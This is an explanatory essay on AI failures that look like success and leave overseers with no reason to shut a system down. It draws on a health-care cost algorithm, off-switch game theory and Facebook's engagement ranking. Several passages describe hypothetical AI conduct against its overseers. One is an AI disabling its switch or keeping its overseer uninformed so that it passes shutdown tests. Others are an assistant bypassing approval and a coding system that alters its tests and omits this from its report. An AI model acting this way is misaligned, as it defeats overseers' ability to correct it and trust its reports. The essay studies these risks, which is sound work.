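# AI misbehavior that looks like success and never prompts a shutdown decision

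## What an off switch needs from the person who holds it

An AI system can do harm, or do its job badly, while scoring well on every measure people use to judge it. A recommendation system may increase clicks while lowering the quality of what people read. A chatbot may give a false answer that its graders like. Such failures matter to AI safety because an *overseer*, a person or body able to stop, correct or withdraw an AI system, has no reason to intervene when the fault never appears in the available evidence.

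A common objection to worries about AI is that somebody can simply switch off a system that misbehaves. The objection is reasonable, because software runs on machines that somebody owns and companies routinely withdraw faulty products. But switching off a misbehaving system takes four steps. Evidence of the fault has to reach an overseer. She then has to recognize it as a fault, where *recognition* means concluding from the available evidence that the system is doing harm or failing at its task. Next, she has to make a *shutdown decision*, which means choosing to switch the system off, pause it or roll it back to an earlier version rather than let it run. Finally, the stop has to work.

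Whether an off switch works gets a good deal of public attention. For example, International Business Times' *Anthropic warns powerful AI could resist shutdown, enable WMD development* (2026) covers the stock-market prospectus of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. There is also a literature on the decision to stop an AI, including a game-theoretic model of the value of a switch in human hands. But before making that decision, the person holding the switch needs evidence of misbehavior and has to recognize it as such. If either is missing, even the most reliable switch goes unused, and the situation looks the same from the outside as one in which the system works.

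Evidence often goes missing because people cannot directly measure what they want. They use a *proxy* instead, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as test scores for learning or clicks for interest. A proxy leaves out *unmeasured goods*, things people value that are not recorded in any score or report used to judge the system. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. But a proxy can fail its users well before that happens, as one did in an American health-care algorithm.

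### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost well

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients most likely to benefit. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the largest of these commercial tools. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

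The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's primary-care doctor, who received background information and considered whether enrollment would help.

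Spending was thus a proxy for medical need. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people cost more on average, the programs exist partly to save money, and insurers record costs carefully. The choice was not unique to one company. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The algorithm did well by that standard for both Black and White patients. At the median risk score, care over the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An administrator checking for under-representation would also have been reassured, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically.

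Obermeyer and colleagues asked a different question. Write R for the risk score and Y for an outcome that the score should track. The score is free of bias in their sense if patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The equation roughly holds when Y is cost but fails when Y is health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers infer from earlier clinical evidence that the diabetes gap alone implies a 30% difference in mortality from all causes.

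To see how this affected who got into the program, the team simulated a ranking without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was that Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. According to the paper, poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may also reduce how much care they seek or receive. Given this gap in spending, the better the algorithm predicted cost, the more surely it understated the needs of Black patients, so its accuracy was a poor reason for reassurance.

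The researchers also tested how much the choice of proxy mattered by training three new predictors in the same way on the hospital's data. The first predicted total cost, the second the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Each did reasonably well even on the outcomes it was not trained to predict. The patients ranked highest by the cost predictor accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the illness predictor. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group under the cost predictor and 26.7% under the illness predictor. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little warning that the two tools would help such different people.

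Doctors had a say over most of the patients the algorithm flagged, but this human check corrected little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew the same number at random from each band of scores. The share would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band. The doctors are not much to blame, because someone who judges patients one at a time can't easily notice a pattern that shows only in a comparison of thousands of patients with equal scores.

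Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault using records that hospitals keep anyway. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, linking their risk scores to insurance claims and to electronic health records, which included diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Companies usually keep their algorithms proprietary, and outside researchers have to infer how they work. This team had rare access to the inputs, the prediction target and what later happened to the patients. According to the paper, researchers had known about the lower spending on Black patients for at least two decades, but the linked records let the team turn that general fact into evidence against a particular system.

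The study's scores begin in 2013, and the paper describes the algorithm as still in national use in October 2019. The fault therefore probably lasted at least six years, even though hospitals, insurers and actuaries had strong commercial reasons to examine the product.

### From evidence to repair, and a dispute about the task

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, with which they had no prior relationship. The company repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried changing what the model predicted, from future cost to an index that combined cost with health, while keeping its structure and inputs. This reduced the excess by 84%,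 to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 they were planning to include similar improvements in a later version. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health-care algorithms.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial-services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive about an algorithm the company sold through its Optum subsidiary. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro. The regulators pressed for a shutdown decision, in the terms above, by calling on the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or else to stop using it.

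UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the program also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors could then address.

The reply is correct about the cost model, but it also shows that people can have evidence of a failure without recognizing it as one. The regulators and the company had the same published findings, which the manufacturer's own data had confirmed, but they disagreed about what the algorithm was for. It worked as a forecast of spending but missed many of the patients who most needed help. An organization that writes the proxy into the specification can meet that specification and see no fault.

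Such tools have since drawn more scrutiny in health policy, though much of it has concerned a different fault, the explicit use of race in formulas. In 2020, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. One formula that critics targeted was the standard estimate of kidney function, which explicitly adjusted for Black patients. Medical societies have moved to take race out of clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of an American Thoracic Society panel that in 2023 rejected the use of race in assessing lung disease. A check for explicit use of race would not have flagged the cost algorithm, which excluded race from the start.

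*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a shift in fairness research from documenting disparities towards debating how to define and measure fairness. One criterion in that debate, equal opportunity, requires a system to select the same proportion of the people who truly qualify for a benefit in every group. This is useful only if somebody knows who truly qualifies. An auditor who used spending to decide who qualifies would repeat the original mistake in the audit.

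The case only partly illustrates Goodhart's law, because the gap between cost and need existed before anyone trained a model on cost, and the study does not show that the algorithm widened it. Systems that optimize hard for a proxy, or that change the behavior they measure, can widen such a gap, and news-feed ranking is a better example of how that happens.

### Why a careful overseer leaves a failing system on

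Failures can go undetected without negligence. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows that an overseer can follow the evidence faithfully and still leave most failing systems running.

Suppose that 5% of systems of a certain kind are failing. The overseer has a performance measure that gives a good reading for 99% of sound systems. It also gives a good reading for 95% of failing ones, because it records little of what goes wrong in them. She sees a good reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her system is failing is

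(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0475 / 0.988 ≈ 4.8%

The reading has moved her from 5% to 4.8%, which is to say hardly at all.

Suppose stopping a sound system does 1 unit of harm, in lost service and wasted effort, and leaving a failing one on does 10. If p is the probability of failure, the expected harm is 1 − p from stopping the system and 10p from leaving it on. Stopping is better only when 10p exceeds 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. At 4.8% she leaves the system on, which is the right decision given her evidence.

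A bad reading would change her mind because it raises the probability of failure to about 21%, but failing systems seldom give one. Among 10,000 systems, 500 are failing, and only 25 of those give a bad reading, so the other 475 keep running.

Suppose she adds a second check whose errors are independent of the first measure's. It flags 70% of failing systems and 1% of sound ones. If it flags a system that had a good reading, the probability that the system is failing rises to about 78%, far above the threshold, so she stops it. The table gives the counts for all 10,000 systems, rounded to whole numbers.

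| Evidence | Failing | Sound | Chance of failure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reading | 25 | 95 | 21% | Stop |
| Good reading, no further check | 475 | 9,405 | 4.8% | Leave on |
| Good reading, check flags | 333 | 94 | 78% | Stop |
| Good reading, check does not flag | 142 | 9,311 | 1.5% | Leave on |

Even a good check misses 142 failing systems, and its silence makes her more confident about them than she was before.

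She could be more cautious. If leaving a failing system on would do more than about 20 times as much harm as stopping a sound one, a 4.8% chance that the system is failing would justify a stop. But the same reasoning would apply to every system with a good reading, so she would shut down nearly 20 sound systems for each failing one. That may be the correct policy when the stakes are that high, but it amounts to not deploying systems of this kind, and the off switch was supposed to make deploying them safe.

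The better remedy is the check. If she leaves on a system with a good reading without checking it, the expected loss is 0.48 units. Checking reduces that to about 0.15, so the check is worth up to 0.33 units per system to her, a third of the loss from stopping a sound system by mistake.

That reasoning assumes she knows that 95% of failing systems look fine, and in practice this is the number she is least likely to know. Suppose she wrongly believes that her measure catches nine failures in ten. A good result then leads her to estimate a 0.5% chance of failure and to value the check at about 0.03 units, less than a tenth of its real value. She may well decide not to buy it, because her misplaced confidence in the measure both hides the fault and makes searching for it look like a waste of money.

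The health-care algorithm fits this pattern closely. Its accurate cost predictions looked like success, and the fault did not make them less likely. The linked health records were the independent check.

### Concealed faults and unmeasured faults

A failing system can look successful for two reasons. It may hide the failure, as when a coding system alters the test its work has to pass and leaves this out of its report. Or nobody may have measured what went wrong, as with the health-care algorithm. Nothing was hidden in that case, and anyone with access to the algorithm's inputs and prediction target could have seen within a minute that it predicted spending rather than illness.

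If 95% of failing systems give good readings, an overseer who sees good readings estimates a 4.8% chance that her system is failing and leaves it on, whether deception or an incomplete dashboard produced those readings. Evidence that a system is honest is therefore not enough to show that it is working well, because everything it says about its performance may be true while it fails at something no one asked about.

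The difference between concealed and unmeasured faults matters a great deal when someone looks for them. An investigator who suspects concealment can search for traces of it, such as altered files or a report that does not match the record of what the system did. That search would have found nothing in the health-care case. But a system that conceals faults may adapt to the check, so that a test that catches 70% of failures this year catches fewer the next. An unmeasured fault doesn't change in response to a test. When the manufacturer ran the researchers' comparison on patients across the country, it found the gap again.

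When a fault is unmeasured, the hard part comes earlier, in thinking of the right quantity to measure and then finding data on it. Obermeyer and colleagues were lucky that hospitals already record diagnoses, blood pressure and blood sugar, which let the researchers compare the proxy with something much closer to the goal. A company has no comparable records to show whether a chatbot has improved its users' judgment or a news feed has left its readers better informed.

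## The Off-Switch Game with full and partial information

The calculation above leaves out the AI's own part in a shutdown decision. An AI that plans ahead could interfere with its off switch, and almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to stay on. A robot built to fetch coffee, for example, cannot fetch it once somebody has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* and looked for conditions under which a robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

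Their game has one human, one robot and one proposed action, which is worth some amount U to the human. She knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, because she cannot write down exactly what she wants. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or presses the switch (0)

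Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot is on her side and merely lacks information about her preferences.

### What the switch adds

A human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting for her yields E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without her, the robot has to choose between acting and switching itself off on the strength of its average estimate, which yields max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse:

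E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. Waiting for an informed human has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, because she blocks the action when it is worth −5. The switch adds 2, the expected loss she prevents.

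Now suppose the human has the same 60:40 belief as the robot and learns nothing more before she decides. The action is worth 1 to her on average, so she always approves it, and waiting for her decision yields 1, the same as acting immediately. The off switch therefore adds no value, even though it works and the robot always defers to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem about the value of information, a version of which the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It says that someone who can learn more for free before choosing should never expect to do worse by learning it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the benefit to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth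 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because she says yes with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average. If the estimate runs from −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so an assistant that is already confident Alice will benefit gains little by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots become less useful if designers make them too unsure. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

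### A human who makes mistakes

An informed human can still judge badly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of error and show that the robot's best move depends on five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each of those two cases. (The main theorem as printed has a wrong subscript, but its proof contains the right formula.)

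Let r be the rate at which she rejects good actions and m the rate at which she lets bad ones through. In the ±5 example, waiting is worth

3(1 − r) − 2m

If both rates equal e, the value of waiting becomes 3 − 5e. The robot does better by waiting than by acting at once as long as e is below 40%. At 40%, both options are worth 1. At 50%, her decisions are no better than chance, and waiting is worth only 0.5.

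The two kinds of error matter differently for the failures at issue here. A human who never rejects a good action but approves every bad one gets 1, the same as if she had learned nothing. Suppose she approves an action whenever it looks good on a measure like the one in the earlier calculation, which gives a good reading for 99% of sound systems and 95% of failing ones. Waiting for her is then worth 3 × 0.99 − 2 × 0.95 = 1.07, so her switch adds 0.07 instead of 2, even though she sometimes presses it.

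*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that Wängberg and colleagues use an artificial setting in which the robot does not learn the human's preferences. This is a fair criticism of the model as a theory of AI assistants, but it does not affect the calculation of the losses caused by the human's errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

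Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her approval rises with the action's true value. The second is the expected value lost through her interventions if they were unrelated to that true value. With a toddler alone in a self-driving car, the first term would be small and the second large, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child would use a switch almost at random. If the human approves everything, π is flat and she never overrules a robot that expects the action to be good, so both terms are zero.

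When the robot is confident, even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting. Neth points out that an assistant might mishear the answer, taking a yes for a no or the reverse. With the hotel estimate that runs from −10 to 90, a mishearing rate of e makes asking worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking without asking is better if the rate is above about 1.2%. Neth also doubts that every AI would value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI designed to give special weight to worst cases may sometimes do better by its own standard if it avoids information.

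### The file-deletion game

So far the human has known everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and adds *partial observability*, meaning that a decision-maker sees only part of what determines whether an outcome is good. The human and her AI assistant each receive a private observation, then play the same game for a shared payoff.

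In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works either on version 1.0 (legacy code) or on version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, for a loss of 5. Legacy code on version 2.0 leaves the files undeleted, for a loss of 1.

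| Version (human sees) | Code (assistant sees) | Payoff if run | Assistant always waits | Best joint policy | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Legacy | +3 | Stopped | Runs | Runs |
| 1.0 | Modern | −5 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2.0 | Legacy | −1 | Runs | Runs | Stopped |
| 2.0 | Modern | +5 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| **Expected payoff** | | | **1** | **7/4** | **2** |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to the human on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1. Although she reasons correctly, she stops legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0 and approves legacy code that will fail on version 2.0.

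The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This gains the +3 and still lets her prevent the crash, for an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair, so a rational assistant working for a rational human should sometimes bypass her switch. Acting without her input, the assistant could get only 1/2. Her judgment therefore adds 1/2 when the assistant asks every time and 5/4 when it asks selectively.

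Under both policies, legacy code runs on version 2.0, either with the human's approval or without anyone asking her. The game ends after that one decision, so she can't find or correct the fault later, though a real user would presumably notice that her files were still there.

### Why a better-informed human may hear fewer questions

The original game is a special case of a more general result. Garber and colleagues call a player's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the state of the world once the other player's observation is known. In some optimal policy pair, the assistant always waits if its own observations are redundant, and in some optimal pair it never waits if the human's are. A player who knows every useful fact the other knows can make the decision alone, even without knowing everything.

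Communication can create the same situation. In the file-deletion game, one message telling the human whether the code is legacy or modern would let her decide every case correctly, for a payoff of 2. But the effects are less predictable when the channel is too narrow to carry all the assistant's information. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message makes an assistant that always waited almost never wait.

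Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant to always wait. She allows the code on 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run type A at once and ask only about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

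This is because, once she can tell version 1.1 from 1.0, she would like to allow type B on 1.1 and gain 3, but she cannot see the code type. If the assistant asks only about type B, she can infer the type from being asked. However, type A then runs on 1.1 without the assistant asking, and loses 2. If the assistant had kept asking every time, her extra knowledge would have raised the payoff only to 7/6.

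More information never lowers the best payoff the human and the AI can achieve together, but how often the AI defers is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Garber and colleagues leave open how often this mismatch occurs outside constructed examples.

### Repeated rounds, costly questions and missed warnings

The models above have a single round and no penalty for asking the human questions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes these assumptions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the Off-Switch Game, and in it an AI learns a human's goals by interacting with her. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to the AI's first proposal by telling it to shut off. The AI learns that this action is bad, but another action might be good in the 99 rounds that remain. Its best move is to disobey the order by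 doing nothing for a round and then proposing something else. Freedman and Gleave largely fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off," so that she can reject one proposal without ending the game.

The time that questions take is harder to eliminate. A household robot that asked before it picked up each mug would be nearly useless, so an AI that weighs the human's time against the benefit of an answer will sometimes act without asking. Long plans make this worse because people judge them less reliably. Freedman and Gleave do find some comfort in how the AI fails in their examples. It typically pauses or becomes cautious, and it is unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected.

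Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which a robot shares its supervisor's goals and knows about a danger, and she has an off switch, but harm still happens. A warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the supervisor cannot see from the floor. The move is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so she values the move at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would allow it. If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, asking would only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot does not ask, and the load probably comes down.

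This would not happen if she and the robot had agreed that it asks only when the shelf is bad, because she would then stop the move as soon as it asked. Without such an agreement, people may well miss what the question implies. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who could not coordinate beforehand tended to think only one or two steps into each other's reasoning. They also show that giving more information to a human who ignores what a question implies can lower the shared payoff, so even a well-meaning assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

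The supervisor might also learn from experience. In the warehouse she would learn quickly, because 90% of the hazardous moves end with dropped or toppled stock. In general, Tong proves that the expected number of rounds before she starts to intervene is at least L/η. L is how far her log-odds of danger have to rise. η is how much she learns on average from one outcome, measured by how much the outcomes she can observe differ between the harmful and harmless cases. Tong assumes that η is above zero, and the bound grows without limit as η shrinks. If a fault makes no difference to anything she observes, η is zero and she could watch the system forever without stopping it. A hospital that checked its risk algorithm only against later spending was close to this situation.

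### When the AI does not share the human's goals

Every result so far assumes that the AI and the human want the same thing. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) relaxes this assumption a little. The two payoffs may differ as long as a single function tracks how much each player gains by changing its own behavior. If asking also lowers the AI's payoff in a suitable way, then extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. Designers would have to set up the interaction so that these conditions hold.

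Without any such link, the incentive to defer can vanish. In the ±5 example, imagine an AI that earns 1 whenever its action goes ahead, whatever the action is worth to the human. It earns 1 by acting at once, but only 0.6 on average by waiting for an informed human, because she blocks the bad 40% of actions. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch. Being unsure of her preferences doesn't remove that reason, since the AI gains nothing by satisfying them.

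The AI also earns 1 by waiting for a human who learns nothing, because she approves everything. If tampering with the switch carries even a small risk, the AI does better by leaving it alone and keeping her uninformed. Such an AI would pass any test of whether it accepts shutdown. It need not have planned this. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research in which training an AI on ratings from people with partial information can lead it to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

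In this example, the switch is worth 2 to the human if she knows U and nothing if she learns nothing about it. This holds whatever the AI is trying to achieve, as long as the switch works and the AI has to wait for her decision.

Letting the assistant use its own judgment is better for the human only if the assistant is likely enough to be cooperative. In the file-deletion game, a cooperative assistant runs only legacy code without asking, which gives a payoff of 7/4, while one that ran everything without asking would give 1/2. Requiring either assistant to ask first would give 1. If t is the probability that the assistant is cooperative, letting it decide is worth 1.75t + 0.5(1 − t), which exceeds 1 only when t is above 40%. Below that, the human should insist on being asked, even though a cooperative assistant would then serve her less well. Garber and colleagues advise caution for a related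 reason: the payoff in a model may omit part of what the human cares about.

Some researchers therefore want obedience to a shutdown order to depend on something more reliable than the AI's uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an AI should have an incentive to accept correction even if its code contains errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, explains in *New paper* that this might mean relying on one small verified module, so that shutdown does not depend on the designers specifying all the AI's beliefs and goals correctly. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective that outranks the task, and proves that an AI designed this way accepts shutdown in a single round of the partially observable game.

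These proposals protect the off switch, but the human needs more than the assistant's deference to know when to use it. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that always waits for the human's decision still ends up running legacy code on version 2.0 with her approval. Nayebi also ranks truthfulness above completing the task, which would help if it led the assistant to volunteer which code it had.

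## News-feed ranking that raises engagement while unmeasured goods decline

Unlike the health-care algorithm, which inherited a gap between its proxy and its goal, news-feed ranking can widen the gap because it influences the behavior it predicts. The ranking determines which posts people see, and publishers and politicians use people's reactions to decide what to post next.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

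Social-media companies mostly rank posts by *engagement*, which covers actions such as liking, commenting, sharing and lingering. For each post that might appear in Alice's feed, software estimates the probability that she will take each action. The company gives every action a weight. In its simplest form, a post's score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the probability of an action and each w is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

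Engagement is an attractive proxy because companies can record it for every user at almost no cost, whereas they rarely find out whether someone was glad to have seen a post. Ranking by engagement treats behavior as a *revealed preference*, so Alice's reply to a post counts as evidence that she wanted to see it, even though she may have replied because it made her furious. Her *stated preference*, which is what she says she wants to see when asked, may well be different.

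### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In early 2018, Facebook rebuilt its news-feed ranking around a new target, interaction between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change, based on internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change was based on research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Staff also had a commercial reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, for reasons the company's data scientists never fully worked out, and staff discussed in internal memos their fear that users would eventually leave.

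Facebook meant the new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to correct an older proxy. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, said at the time that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing interactions with other people.

The company put the first version together in little more than a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the main weights for the first half of 2018:

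- a like: 1 point
- a reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text: 5 points
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting only shared a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

To set these values, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also analyzed experiments on whether extra likes or comments led people to post more. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told CNN that the research looked quite limited because the internal document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

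As a result, a short insult could earn as many points as a kind remark of the same length. Suppose Alice has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of leaving a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. She has a 2% chance of liking a provocative post about race, but a 6% chance of joining the argument under it. That post scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.06 × 30 = 1.82. Even if the multiplier for strangers reduces its score to 0.55, it still ranks above the photo.

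The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 indicated that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note that lists time looking at News Feed among the gains. Users also benefited. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

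Signs of decline came from evidence outside these measures. Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In November a company researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

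In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social-media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Some of this testimony may be biased. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs nasty campaigns has a reason to blame the platform for them. But Facebook's own surveys and click data supported the testimony.

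### What Facebook changed, and when

In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of one part of the formula for civic and health information. That part had boosted posts likely to be shared or commented on further down a chain of reshares, and early tests suggested that weakening it limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change. By her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," so the launch depended on how the change affected the same proxy it was meant to correct.

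Other adjustments came slowly. In 2020 staff planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after earlier reducing it to 1.5 points. In August 2021, more than three and a half years after the launch, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

The company responded much faster when MSI hurt a metric it already tracked. In April 2018 it found that the new ranking was reducing daily use of its Android app in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a mix with more video. The earliest fix for divisive and false content that Hagey and Horwitz date came almost two years after the discouraging surveys.

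Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan ones had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change," because earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. Neither reply shows whether MSI made the feed worse.

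Outsiders learned of the internal findings only in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents. But some overseers inside the company had seen evidence of the fault within months, and they lacked a reason to act that counted as much as the rising metrics.

### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains mathematically how a useful optimizer can become harmful. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. The AI improves its objective step by step, but that objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

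A case with two attributes is enough to see the problem. Suppose a company has 10 units of users' attention to divide between x, which it measures, and y, which it does not. The true value is

V = √x + √y

so each extra unit of either attribute adds less than the unit before.

| Measured x | Unmeasured y | True value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | +0.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | −0.47 |
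| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | −0.84 |

The measured score rises at every step. Optimization helps at first because x is scarce, so a unit of attention does more good there than in y. After the even split, a unit does more good in y, so further optimization lowers true value. Most of this loss comes from the last unit, which reduces true value by nearly twice as much as the previous four combined. An overseer who compared the third row with the first would find no loss, even if she could measure true value perfectly.

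Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute and get a higher score, so the optimization would not have settled.

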